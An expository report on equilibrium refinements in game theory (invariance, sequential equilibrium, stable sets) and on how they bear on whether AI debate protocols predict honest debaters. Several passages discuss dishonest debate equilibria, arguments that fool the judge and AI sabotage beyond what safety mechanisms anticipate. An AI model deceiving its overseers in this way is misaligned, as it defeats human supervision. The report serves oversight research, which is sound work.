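# Invariance to irrelevant strategies and equilibrium predictions for AI debate

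## Games, equilibria and debate as a way to oversee AI

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides who won. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training both systems on this contest, so that each learns whatever raises its chance of winning. They conjectured that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, they hoped, both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, in which neither could win more often by changing only its own strategy. The judge would only need to follow the dispute, without knowing the answer. Researchers have since proposed quite different rules for the contest, called debate protocols. These researchers still predict honesty at equilibrium,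 but they do not always mean the same thing by "equilibrium".

Game theorists have disagreed for decades about which equilibria to expect. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, listed invariance among the conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing. Roughly, a theory that selects equilibria should give the same answer for two games that differ only in strategically irrelevant ways. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, applied the same requirement to games enlarged by adding irrelevant strategies or players. Debate protocols also grow as models gain abilities and developers add agents, so a prediction that debaters will be honest is of little use if it holds only for the original game.

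### A small game

Ruth has made a finding and can publish it or stay silent. If she publishes, Sam can accept the finding or dispute it. If Ruth stays silent, they each get a payoff of 2. If she publishes and Sam accepts the finding, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If he disputes it, they both get 0. These payoffs account for everything the players care about.

Drawn as a tree, the game starts at Ruth's choice. The branch for silence ends at once, while the branch for publishing leads to Sam's choice and then to two possible endings. The same game also fits in a table, with Ruth's payoff first in each cell:

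| | Sam would accept | Sam would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth publishes | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ruth stays silent | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A strategy is a plan for every point in the tree where the player might have to choose. Sam therefore has a strategy even if Ruth stays silent and he never gets to act, which is why the bottom row has two cells with the same payoffs.

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. One equilibrium is for Ruth to publish and Sam to accept, since Ruth would fall from 3 to 2 by staying silent and Sam from 1 to 0 by disputing. Another is for Ruth to stay silent and Sam to plan to dispute if she publishes. Ruth would then fall from 2 to 0 by publishing, and Sam's plan doesn't affect his payoff while she stays silent. The definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to prefer either outcome.

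Sam's plan to dispute is still flawed, because accepting never gives him a lower payoff and gives him a higher one if Ruth publishes. Accepting is therefore his dominant strategy, and disputing is weakly dominated. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative, or some random mixture of alternatives, gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium can't include a strictly dominated strategy, but it can include a weakly dominated one, such as Sam's plan to dispute.

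If Sam instead loses exactly what Ruth gains, the game is zero-sum. Ruth can guarantee herself 2 by staying silent, and Sam can keep her from getting more by planning to dispute. That payoff of 2 is called the value of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the solution of such a game as its unique Nash equilibrium, which is a little loose, because this game has infinitely many equilibria. If Sam plans to dispute with any probability of at least one third, publishing earns Ruth at most 2 on average, so she still has no reason to publish. Ruth's payoff is 2 in every equilibrium.

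### Refinements and beliefs

A refinement is a principle that removes some Nash equilibria from consideration. The best known is subgame perfection. A subgame starts at a single point in the tree, which the player who moves there can identify, and includes everything that follows. A subgame perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In the original game in the table, Sam's choice begins a subgame. There he gets 1 by accepting and 0 by disputing, so his plan to dispute is not an equilibrium of that subgame. This rules out the equilibrium in which his threat to dispute keeps Ruth silent and so is never tested, and leaves only the one in which she publishes.

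Subgame perfection rules out less when players cannot see everything. Suppose Ruth can also publish a fabricated finding, which Sam cannot distinguish from the real one. If he accepts it, Ruth gets 1 and Sam gets 0; if he disputes it, Ruth gets 0 and Sam gets 1. Sam no longer knows which point of the tree he has reached, so his choice does not begin a subgame, and the equilibrium in which Ruth stays silent is now subgame perfect.

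Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, deals with such cases by adding beliefs. At every point where a player may have to move, the player must assign probabilities to what has happened so far and choose the best action given those probabilities. If play reaches that point, the probabilities must follow from the players' strategies. Otherwise they can't be calculated that way, so Kreps and Wilson required that they be the limit of the beliefs players would hold if everyone made every possible move with some tiny probability.

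In the example, let *q* be Sam's probability that a published finding is fabricated. His average payoff is 1 − *q* if he accepts and *q* if he disputes, so he disputes if *q* is above one half. If he expects Ruth to stay silent, the requirement on beliefs leaves *q* open, since the tiny probabilities can be in any ratio, and silence is therefore still a sequential equilibrium. Yet fabrication can never earn Ruth more than 1, while silence earns her 2 for certain, so Sam seems to have no reason to suspect her of fabricating. Forward induction means reading an unexpected move as the choice of someone who had a reason to make it. Under theories that include it, Sam would accept.

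Theorists have not agreed on when to stop refining equilibrium concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the number of possible refinements seems to have no limit in principle, because there may be no limit to people's intuitions about what a rational player would do. For that reason, theorists who use games to describe behaviour rather than to define rationality often distrust refinement and prefer to ask what players learn from experience.

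Debate may not escape these difficulties, even though most debate protocols are zero-sum and every equilibrium then has the same value. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, studied game-playing programs that compute a rough plan for a whole game and then improve parts of it during play. To do this safely, the program solves a small zero-sum auxiliary game in which the opponent may choose how play arrived at the current position. This auxiliary game typically has infinitely many equilibria, which all have the same value there but perform very differently in the full game. In one example, based on matching pennies, an equilibrium of the auxiliary game has a player forfeit half the time, although forfeiting is strictly dominated in the full game. When Kubíček and colleagues required sensible play even at points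 that the auxiliary equilibrium never reaches, exploitability, the amount that a perfectly prepared opponent can gain, fell by more than 50% in some benchmark games. None of these games was a debate, but a designer who analyses a simplified debate and then runs a richer one is in a similar position, because bad play that doesn't reduce a debater's payoff in the simplified game may reduce it substantially in the real one.

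### What debate designers mean by equilibrium

More directly, a shared value does not settle the matter because it fixes only how often each side wins, while the people who run the debate want a correct answer. Suppose the judge cannot tell a certain false answer from the true one and picks a winner by tossing a coin. Two debaters who both give the true answer each win half the time, as do two who both give the false one. No debater in either pair would win more often by switching answers. Anyone who predicts honesty has to rule out the dishonest pair or show that the protocol does not allow it.

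Papers on debate differ in which equilibrium they assume. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) divides a debate into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. The argumentation phase is a zero-sum game in which both sides see every move, so it has a value, and the analysis can replace the whole exchange of arguments with that value. The paper measures a protocol by the error that remains under optimal play, by default in the worst case that equilibrium play allows. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) uses the best case instead. It models debaters who may care about the truth as well as about winning, and the equilibria vary a good deal with the length of the debate, the weight on truth and the frequency of errors. To choose among them, the model adds an "epistemic planner" who steers the debaters to the equilibrium most favourable to truth. As a further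 check, the paper also uses the equilibrium that gives the debaters the highest payoffs. Picking the best equilibrium is reasonable in a study of what debate could achieve, but doing so in an argument that a system is safe would assume the conclusion.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) count a protocol as successful only if the answering debater gives correct answers to almost all questions in every Stackelberg equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, one player, the leader (here the answering debater), commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this concept because their proof builds the opponent's strategy by repeatedly playing the leader against itself, which is possible only once the leader's strategy is fixed.

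Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, regard this as a weakness and offer a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, apart from a small chance of error. Under the Stackelberg guarantee, the honest debater has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. With a dominant strategy, the honest debater can follow one prescribed method against any opponent. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training much more stable and tractable. This is plausible, but the theorems do not establish it. A dominant strategy also does not always rule out other equilibria. For example, accepting was dominant for Sam, but the game still had an equilibrium in which he planned to dispute.

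The discussion so far concerns which equilibria exist, not whether training finds one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and its first key claim is that training does find one. To support this claim, the developer must show that an efficient pair of models at an approximate global equilibrium exists, that training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is approximately a global one. The equilibrium is between policies, or sets of model weights, and not between the moves of a single debate. Each policy covers all debates, and at equilibrium neither debater could improve its expected payoff by using a different policy. A model could therefore argue badly in some rare kind of debate and still be part of an approximate equilibrium, because rare debates hardly affect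 the expected payoff.

The models' limits also affect what kind of game a debate is. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a debate in which both sides see every move can behave like a game with hidden information if the models lack the capacity to use what they see. Subgame perfection is weak in such games, as the example of the fabricated finding showed. If the judge is a player who draws strategic conclusions from the arguments, rather than a fixed rule for picking a winner, the game has three players and need not be zero-sum.

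The UK AI Security Institute hosts the Alignment Project, a global fund of over £15 million for research on AI control and alignment. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, includes the questions of how robust alignment proposals are to different equilibrium concepts and which solution concepts are correct for interactions between AI systems. A solution concept is any rule that selects some of a game's equilibria, or sets of them, as its solutions. According to the agenda, subgame perfection may be too narrow where AI systems can credibly commit themselves, for instance by showing each other some of their code. In Ruth and Sam's original game, subgame perfection rules out Sam's threat to dispute as empty. But if Sam could prove to Ruth in advance that he had bound himself to dispute, the threat would work. She would stay silent, and he would get 2 instead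 of 1.

### Additions to the theory's game and additions to the protocol

If Ruth had a second way to publish the same true finding in the original game, with the same payoffs, and Sam could not tell which way she had used, nothing that either of them cares about would change. But Sam's choice would no longer begin a subgame, so subgame perfection would permit silence, which it had excluded. Sequential equilibrium avoids this flaw and still excludes silence, because Sam should accept the finding whichever way he thinks Ruth published it. An invariant theory would have to keep the same prediction whenever an irrelevant option is added, and much of the difficulty is in saying which options count as irrelevant. The fabricated finding, for example, was strictly dominated, so Ruth had no use for it, but it gave Sam a new possibility to worry about.

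If Ruth instead gets a new option with a payoff of 4 whatever Sam does, she will take it, and any sensible theory should change its prediction. But if Ruth and Sam were debaters and the new option were an argument that fools the judge every time, the protocol would fail. Protocol robustness means that a protocol's outcome stays the same when options or agents are added to the game, whether or not the additions give the players new incentives. A perfectly invariant theory can correctly predict that a fragile protocol will fail. A theory that is not invariant can also wrongly suggest that a protocol is fragile, because its prediction can change when an old option is merely listed twice.

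The Alignment Project's agenda also includes the question about protocols, framed as how well safety mechanisms hold up when an AI system can take actions that nobody anticipated. Economists have a partial answer for contracts. A 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll favours a simple contract that pays a worker a fixed share of output when the employer does not know what the worker is able to do. The result assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. According to the agenda, AI safety cannot rely on that assumption.

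The argument for invariance is about rationality. Govindan and Wilson present their version as an instance of the rule that a decision should not depend on how it is framed. That is a strong argument if the players reason their way to an equilibrium. But AI debaters get their strategies from training, which may well respond to framing, for example to how many copies of an option the model can find. So invariance could be a poor guide to what trained systems do even if it is a good test of a theory of rational play.

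Economists have used refinements of this family to study limit pricing, signalling, adverse selection and voting. No published work appears to apply Kohlberg and Mertens's stability to AI debate, and the applications to debate protocols in the following sections are original to this report.

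## One game drawn in different ways: Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986

When Ruth could also publish a fabricated finding, silence remained a sequential equilibrium, because Sam could suspect a fabrication if she published. The main example in the 1986 paper by Kohlberg and Mertens has the same structure. Player I can take a sure (2, 2) or make one of two other moves, and player II then responds without knowing which of the two it was. The outcome (2, 2) comes from a sequential equilibrium if the tree gives player I a single three-way choice, but not if it gives player I two choices in succession, even though both players have the same options in each tree.

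### One choice or two

Ruth and Sam's game works the same way once one of its payoffs can vary. Let *x* be Ruth's payoff when she publishes the true finding and Sam disputes it. In the previous section, *x* was 0.

| | Sam would accept | Sam would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth stays silent | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ruth publishes the true finding | 3, 1 | *x*, 0 |
| Ruth publishes a fabricated finding | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

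Suppose first that *x* is 1, perhaps because some readers side with Ruth anyway. If she makes a single three-way choice, silence is still a sequential equilibrium, because Sam may suspect a fabrication and plan to dispute. Publishing would then earn Ruth at most 1.

Ruth could instead decide in two steps, first whether to publish anything and then which finding to publish. Sam still sees only that she has published. Her second decision begins a subgame in which the true finding earns her more than the fabricated one, whether Sam accepts (3 against 1) or disputes (1 against 0). So in the subgame's only equilibrium, she publishes the true finding and he accepts it. Ruth therefore expects 3 from publishing and has no reason to stay silent. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) gives a similar pair of trees, in which splitting one choice into two removes a safe outcome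 worth 3 to the first player and leaves one worth 4.

If *x* is 0, splitting the choice does not rule out silence. If Sam will dispute, both findings earn Ruth nothing, so she may as well fabricate, and then he is right to dispute. That is an equilibrium of the subgame, and Ruth stays silent to avoid it. Kohlberg and Mertens dealt with this variant by drawing a coin toss between existing moves as a separate move. Suppose that after passing up her first chance to settle on silence, Ruth can toss a fair coin, then stay silent on heads or publish the true finding on tails. On average the toss earns her 2.5 if Sam would accept and 1 if he would dispute, compared with 1 and 0 for fabricating. Fabrication is now strictly dominated within the subgame, so Sam can trust and accept whatever she publishes. Silence is ruled out here too, even though Ruth could always have tossed a coin and acted on the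 result.

Hillas and Kohlberg use this device on another game from the 1986 paper. The first player can take a safe 2 or enter a contest with two equilibria, one worth 4 to that player and the other worth 1. By forward induction, nobody would give up a sure 2 to play for 1, so if the first player enters, the second should infer that the first is playing for the 4. Subgame perfection also permits the outcome in which the first player takes the safe 2. But when Hillas and Kohlberg added the option of tossing a weighted coin, which picks the safe 2 three times in four and otherwise enters and plays for the 4, subgame perfection alone gave the same answer as forward induction. They found the same pattern in every example they examined. So a theorist who accepts backward induction but distrusts forward induction may have to give up invariance as well.

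### The inessential changes

Kohlberg and Mertens regard a change to the tree as inessential if it should not matter to a rational player. The changes they accept, most of which go back to a 1952 paper by F. B. Thompson, are these:

- swapping the order of two moves when neither player sees the other's move before choosing;
- splitting one player's choice into successive choices, or joining successive choices into one;
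- adding or removing a decision that has no effect on anything that follows;
- merging or separating two decision points of one player that the player's own earlier choices already keep apart;
- adding or removing a move that only randomises among moves the player already has.

The normal form of a game is a payoff table that lists every complete plan. In the two-step tree Ruth has four plans, because "stay silent, but publish the true finding if I do publish" and "stay silent, but fabricate if I do publish" count separately. Whatever Sam does, each player's payoff is the same under either of these two plans, so merging them produces the three-row table above. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger explain in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that two trees can be turned into each other by Thompson's changes exactly when merging such duplicates gives the same table for both. Kohlberg and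 Mertens also delete any row or column that merely repeats a random mixture of others, which removes Ruth's coin toss. The result is the reduced normal form, and their invariance condition requires that a solution depend only on it.

### Why one equilibrium is not enough

Besides invariance, Kohlberg and Mertens required backward induction, which means sensible play at every point of the tree, including points the players do not expect to reach. They also required iterated dominance, which means that a solution must survive the deletion of a dominated strategy, since everyone knows that a rational player would not use it. Finally, they wanted every game to have a solution (existence) and no solution to use a weakly dominated strategy (admissibility).

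No single equilibrium can always meet these conditions. Hillas and Kohlberg repeat two games from the 1986 paper that show why. This is one of them:

| | Player II plays L | Player II plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player I plays T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player I plays M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player I plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

T strictly dominates M and B for player I. Player II is indifferent between L and R when player I plays T, so only the strategies that player I will not use can break the tie. If we delete B, L is never worse for player II than R and is better against M, so admissibility selects (T, L), which is worth 3 to player I. If we delete M instead, the same reasoning gives (T, R), which is worth 2, so no single equilibrium is consistent with both deletions.

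The other game sets invariance against backward induction. Player I can take a sure 1 or play matching pennies for stakes of 2:

| | Player II plays L | Player II plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player I plays T | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Player I plays M | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| Player I plays B | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

The game can be redrawn so that player I, after declining the sure payoff, has an extra move that plays T with probability α and M otherwise. This move duplicates a mixture of existing strategies, so the reduced normal form is the same for every α. In the tree, however, backward induction requires player II to leave player I indifferent between B and the new move. If *l* is the probability of L, B earns player I 2 − 4*l* and the new move earns α + (1 − α)(4*l* − 2). Setting these equal gives *l* = (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α), which is 5/12 when α = 1/2 and approaches 1/4 as α approaches 1. Backward induction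 therefore requires a different *l* for each tree, even though invariance requires the same solution for all of them.

In this second game, player I takes the sure 1 in every tree, so the conflict affects only player II's plan for an event that never occurs. The first game is more troubling because player I's payoff depends on which strategy we delete.

Kohlberg and Mertens concluded that a solution should be a set of equilibria. They called the departure from single equilibria relatively minor, because their sets shrink to single points in generic games, those without special coincidences among the payoffs. But a tree with an early exit always produces coincidences in its table, such as the repeated 2, 2 in the row for Ruth's silence, so the sets need not shrink to single points there. If the payoffs at the ends of the tree are generic, though, all the equilibria in one connected set lead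 to the same outcome. A connected solution can then predict what players will do even if it leaves open what they would do at points they never reach.

Hillas and Kohlberg offer a reason for accepting this vagueness. They treat player II's mixed strategy as a description of what player I expects player II to do, and a player who takes a sure payoff doesn't need an exact forecast. They call their understanding "very incomplete and sketchy" and admit that the explanation has problems when a third player's best choice depends on the strategy left vague.

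### Stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens defined a stable set as a smallest closed set of equilibria that meets the following condition. Whatever slight errors we build into the players' strategies, the resulting game must have an equilibrium close to some member of the set. Which member that is may depend on the errors.

In symbols, following the statement by Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, let δₙ be a small positive probability for each player *n*, and let ηₙ be a mixed strategy that gives every pure strategy of that player some positive probability. In the perturbed game *G*(δ, η), a player who picks the pure strategy *s*ₙ in fact plays

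(1 − δₙ)*s*ₙ + δₙηₙ.

A closed set *S* of equilibria of the original game *G* has the required property if, for every ε > 0, there is a number *d* > 0 such that *G*(δ, η) has an equilibrium within ε of *S* for any η whenever every δₙ lies between 0 and *d*. The set is stable if it has this property and no smaller closed subset does.

For Ruth and Sam, the definition rules out silence whether *x* is 0 or 1. Some small errors lead Ruth to publish the true finding by accident more often than the fabricated one. Sam should then accept whatever she publishes, so she should publish on purpose. She could restore his suspicion only by fabricating deliberately, and that never earns her more than 1. The perturbed game therefore has no equilibrium near silence. The equilibrium in which she publishes the true finding and Sam accepts survives all small errors, because each player would lose by changing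 strategy alone. It therefore forms a stable set by itself.

In every equilibrium of matching pennies with the sure payoff, player I chooses T and player II chooses L with a probability *l* between 1/4 and 3/4. If player I slips into M more often than into B, the nearby equilibrium of the perturbed game has *l* = 1/4. If player I slips into B more often, it has *l* = 3/4. The stable set therefore contains only these two equilibria. Backward induction in the tree as first drawn, without the coin, requires *l* = 1/2, so stability has a flaw: the stable set contains no sequential equilibrium of that tree.

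Here player I still chooses T, but Faruk Gul found a game with a stable set whose outcome differs from that of the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens included Gul's example in their paper and treated their definition of stability as a first attempt. They also tried larger classes of perturbation. Sets that survive one such class, called fully stable sets, always contain an equilibrium that is sequential in every tree with the same table, but, unlike stable sets, they can include weakly dominated strategies.

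Mertens repaired this in a series of papers, mainly in 1989 and 1991. His definition uses a graph that places all the equilibria of each slightly perturbed game above the perturbation that produces it. The 1986 definition requires only that some part of the graph near the set include a point above every small perturbation. Mertens also required this part to be connected and to cover the perturbations in a way that no continuous deformation can undo while its edge stays fixed. His exact condition uses homology, a tool from topology for detecting such coverings. In the pennies game, connectedness extends the solution from the two equilibria to the whole range from 1/4 to 3/4, which includes what backward induction requires for every α. Mertens's sets satisfy all the 1986 conditions and several more, including one about added players that matters in the next section.

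The repair made the theory hard to use, and few economists know the mathematics it requires. Govindan and Wilson's 2006 article arrives at the original kind of stability in a different way. It proves that any theory satisfying invariance and a strong form of backward induction selects only sets of equilibria that survive every small error, though these need not be the smallest such sets. The strong form requires each selected set to include, for every way of perturbing the strategies, an equilibrium that those perturbations support and that is sensible throughout the tree. The theorem still assumes errors, but it makes stability harder to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity for anyone who accepts both principles.

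### Does the payoff table contain enough?

Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection, rejected the reduction to a payoff table because it discards information. A player in a tree reconsiders when a later decision arrives, and a table has no later decisions. Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium reflects a similar view, since it requires play that would be reasonable if the game restarted at each point. On this view, the two-step tree and the three-way tree put Ruth in different situations, because only the two-step tree has a point where she must compare just the true finding and the fabricated one.

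Hillas and Kohlberg, restating the 1986 position, reply that a player who plans in advance can consider everything that would matter later, and that it affects the player's incentives in the same way as it would then. Ruth, for example, can compare the two findings whenever she likes. They don't deny that games unfold over time or that arguments from the tree are valid. Invariance makes backward induction more demanding, because a solution must hold up in every tree with the same reduced table, including those with added coin tosses. Their claim covers only which behaviour is self-enforcing, not what people will actually play.

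Selten's work with John Harsanyi, which assumed that every move carries a small chance of error, suggests a further objection. If errors occur independently at each move, splitting a choice into two steps changes how likely each mistake is. In a three-way choice, Ruth might fabricate by mistake as easily as she might publish the truth by mistake. In the two-step tree, if she publishes by mistake, she still has another decision to make, which she will probably get right. Hillas and Kohlberg answer that any real chance of error belongs in the description of the game. Once we add the errors as chance events, the two trees have different tables, so invariance no longer requires us to treat them as the same game. This answers the formal objection, but the modeller must still find out how often each error occurs.

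Abreu and Pearce (1984) made a more formal challenge in *On the inconsistency of certain axioms on solution concepts for non-cooperative games*. They examined four axioms that Kohlberg had discussed at a 1981 conference in Berkeley: dependence on the normal form alone, existence, consistency when dominated strategies are removed, and consistency with subgames. They showed that two different subsets of these axioms are each inconsistent, and attributed this to the information lost in moving from the tree to the table. The pennies game shows one way such a conflict arises. Kohlberg and Mertens avoided the contradiction by requiring only that a solution contain a solution of the smaller game, not that the two match. This doesn't show that Abreu and Pearce were wrong about the cause. One can respond to the same conflict by giving up single equilibria or by giving up invariance.

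Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate a serious drawback of the first response with a game that Mertens devised, in which both players see every move and there is only one subgame perfect equilibrium. When they add two mixtures as moves, the new tree also has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, but it is far from the old one and ends the game at a different point. Anyone who accepts both invariance and backward induction must therefore accept a solution that includes much more than the original equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg accept this, but a critic could reasonably count it against invariance.

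Quesada (2001) continued the philosophical side of the dispute with *The normal form is not sufficient*, published in *Economics and Philosophy*, which argued against the principle that the table holds everything needed to solve a game. The traditional defence, which Roger Myerson traced to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that the analysis loses nothing by assuming that all players choose their complete plans before play begins. Critics again reply that planning in advance doesn't change the players' incentives. For AI debate the assumption is unusually realistic, because a trained debater's policy is a complete plan that exists before the debate starts.

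Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger later raised a problem with going back from the table to the tree. In their example, player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and finally player 1 chooses between two endings, so the game has four possible endings. Merging player 1's duplicate plans leaves three plans for player 1 and two for player 2. A player with only two or three plans can have only one decision point, and no tree in which each player has one decision point produces the right endings. To recover what happens in an equilibrium of the reduced table, we also have to know which plans were merged.

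This does not refute invariance, which requires only that a theory's predictions correspond across trees. But Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also point out that a payoff table cannot distinguish two plans that lead to the same ending from two that lead to different endings with equal payoffs. This distinction matters a great deal in debate because, when the judge cannot tell a false answer from the true one and tosses a coin, the reduced normal form may merge the two answers. The analyst therefore has to keep a separate record of which endings are truthful.

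Hillas and Kohlberg go beyond the reduced table and argue that even payoffs matter only through each player's best replies. In one of their games, two equilibria are worth (9, 9) and (8, 8). They subtract 7 from each player's payoff when the other player makes a particular choice. This changes nobody's best reply, because a player cannot affect the other's choice, but the equilibria are now worth (2, 2) and (8, 8). A rule that picks the equilibrium with the highest payoffs would switch from the first to the second. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* uses such a rule as one of its checks, so this part of its analysis depends on payoff differences that Hillas and Kohlberg regard as irrelevant to whether behaviour is self-enforcing.

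These replies don't help if the players doubt the description of the game. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine showed in 1988 that if an unexpected move can be a sign that the payoffs were not as described, every Nash equilibrium can be self-enforcing. The case against silence therefore holds only if Sam is more sure of Ruth's payoffs than of her plan. Otherwise, he might see her publish and conclude that he had misjudged how much she gains from fabrication.

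### When there are infinitely many arguments

The theory of stable sets is about games with finitely many strategies. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) extends a simpler refinement, Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975), to games with infinitely many. Selten's definition requires a player's strategy to remain a best reply when the other players make small mistakes. In a finite game, we can give every possible mistake some positive probability. This is impossible with a continuous range of actions, so the new definition instead requires that, for every possible pattern of mistakes, some nearby play includes that pattern and has a best reply that is also nearby. The two definitions agree in finite games.

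They then tested a weak form of invariance, which requires a perfect equilibrium to remain perfect after actions with identical payoffs are merged. This requirement can fail with ordinary probabilities. In their example, player 1 always does better with action D than with action U. Player 2 picks a positive whole number or infinity. Both 1 and infinity give player 2 a payoff of 0 whatever player 1 does, so the two choices are duplicates. Any other number *n* gives player 2 a payoff of 1/*n* if player 1 plays U and −1/*n*² if player 1 plays D.

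If player 1 plays U by mistake 1% of the time, player 2's best choice is 198, which earns a very small profit. As mistakes become rarer, the best choice becomes larger, and larger numbers count as closer to infinity. Infinity is therefore part of a perfect equilibrium and the number 1 is not, even though the two always give the same payoffs.

Flesch and colleagues proved that the weak form of invariance holds if players may use finitely additive probabilities, a looser kind that lets a strategy put all its weight on the numbers as a whole while giving each single number a probability of zero. In the same example, neither 1 nor infinity is then part of a perfect equilibrium, and player 2 must use a strategy that spreads its weight in this way. Only some of these strategies qualify, although they all have the same payoffs, so stronger forms of invariance still fail.

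Debaters argue in free text, and they can create an enormous number of duplicates because an argument can often be reworded without changing anyone's chance of winning. A length limit keeps the number of arguments finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the units in which language models write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, but the finite theory still applies in principle. If an analyst allows arguments of unlimited length or places them on a continuous scale for convenience, that theory no longer applies, and the analyst has to decide which arguments count as close to one another. An honest answer could then be accepted in one wording and rejected in another with the same payoffs, because slightly more profitable arguments lie near only one of them. To test whether a prediction of honesty depends on that decision, the analyst could impose a length limit and check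 whether the prediction stays the same as the limit grows.

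## Adding a useless move or an outside player: Govindan and Wilson, 2025

Kohlberg and Mertens's invariance condition covers only additions that repeat something a player could already do, and few real additions do that. Ruth's fabricated finding, for example, doesn't repeat any of her other options, although she never has a reason to use it. Govindan and Wilson looked for a wider definition of "irrelevant" that would cover some such moves, as well as players who join a game without affecting it. But if the definition is too wide, no reasonable theory can keep its predictions unchanged by every addition that counts as irrelevant.

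### Two useless rows with opposite effects

Suppose player 1 has only one strategy, Top, and player 2 chooses between Left and Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |

Player 2 gets 2 either way, so both choices are equilibria and neither is dominated. If player 1 gains a second strategy with payoffs (1, 1) against Left and (1, 0) against Right, player 1 will not use it, but it makes Right weakly dominated, so admissibility selects Left. If the new strategy instead has payoffs (1, 0) against Left and (1, 1) against Right, admissibility selects Right.

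This is the conflict from Kohlberg and Mertens's three-row game in the previous section, with rows added instead of deleted. If adding a strictly dominated strategy must never change the solution, admissibility would require the one-row game to have Left alone as its solution and also Right alone. Because player 2 was indifferent, a new row that gives player 2 payoffs of 1 for Left and 0.999 for Right would make Left the solution just as payoffs of 1 and 0 would.

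Govindan and Wilson contrast these rows with one that pays (1, 2) against both Left and Right. Player 1 has no use for this row either, but it gives player 2 the same payoffs as Top. Left and Right therefore remain equally good for player 2, whatever probability player 2 assigns to each row, so it is reasonable to expect the same solution as before. Mertens had already argued more generally that if we copy a player's strategy and make the copy worse by subtracting a constant from that player's payoffs, nobody else has a reason to behave differently.

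All three rows are equally useless to player 1. They differ only in what player 2 should do if player 1 plays one by mistake.

### A move that changes no equilibrium outcome

Another approach is to call a move irrelevant if the game has the same equilibrium outcomes with it as without it. Govindan and Wilson give an example that casts doubt on this approach. Their game has two equilibrium outcomes, with payoffs (3, 6) and (4, 3), and only (3, 6) survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies. When they give player 1 another move, the game still has the same two outcomes, but now only (4, 3) survives.

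A table with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Player 2 can play Left, play Right, or take an outside option that ends the game with payoffs (4, 3). Player 1 chooses a row without seeing player 2's choice.

| | Player 2 exits | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 3 | 3, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Right earns player 2 at most 1, compared with 3 for exiting, so we can delete Right. Top is then at least as good as Bottom against every remaining strategy and better against Left, so we delete Bottom. Player 2 now prefers the 6 from Left to the 3 from exiting, and the outcome is (3, 6). The game also has equilibria in which player 2 exits because player 1 is likely enough to play Bottom, but the deletions remove them.

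Now add a row called Middle:

| | Player 2 exits | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 3 | 3, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 4, 3 | 3, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Bottom | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Right is no longer dominated, because it earns player 2 a payoff of 8 against Middle. But Middle now weakly dominates Top, so Top is eliminated first. Against the remaining rows, Right is always better for player 2 than Left, so Left is eliminated next. Bottom is then at least as good for player 1 as Middle and better against Right, so Middle is eliminated too. Player 2 now prefers the 3 from exiting to the 1 from Right, and the outcome is (4, 3).

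The larger game has no new equilibrium outcomes. If player 2 played Right with any probability, player 1 would prefer Middle to Top. Player 2 would then prefer Right to Left, player 1 would respond with Bottom, and player 2 would do better to exit. So player 2 never plays Right in equilibrium, and against Left, Middle leads to the same (3, 6) as Top. But adding Middle changes the effect of a mistake. In the smaller game, player 1 keeps playing Top even if player 2 occasionally plays Right by mistake. In the larger game, the slightest chance of such a mistake makes Middle better than Top, which gives player 2 a reason to play Right on purpose.

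Govindan and Wilson acknowledge that their example doesn't prove conclusively that a condition on the equilibria alone is too weak, because the larger game has the same outcomes as the smaller one but strictly more equilibria. The tables above have the same limitation, since player 1 can now mix Top with some Middle when player 2 plays Left. But Govindan and Wilson say that known techniques can also produce two games with identical equilibria that differ in robustness.

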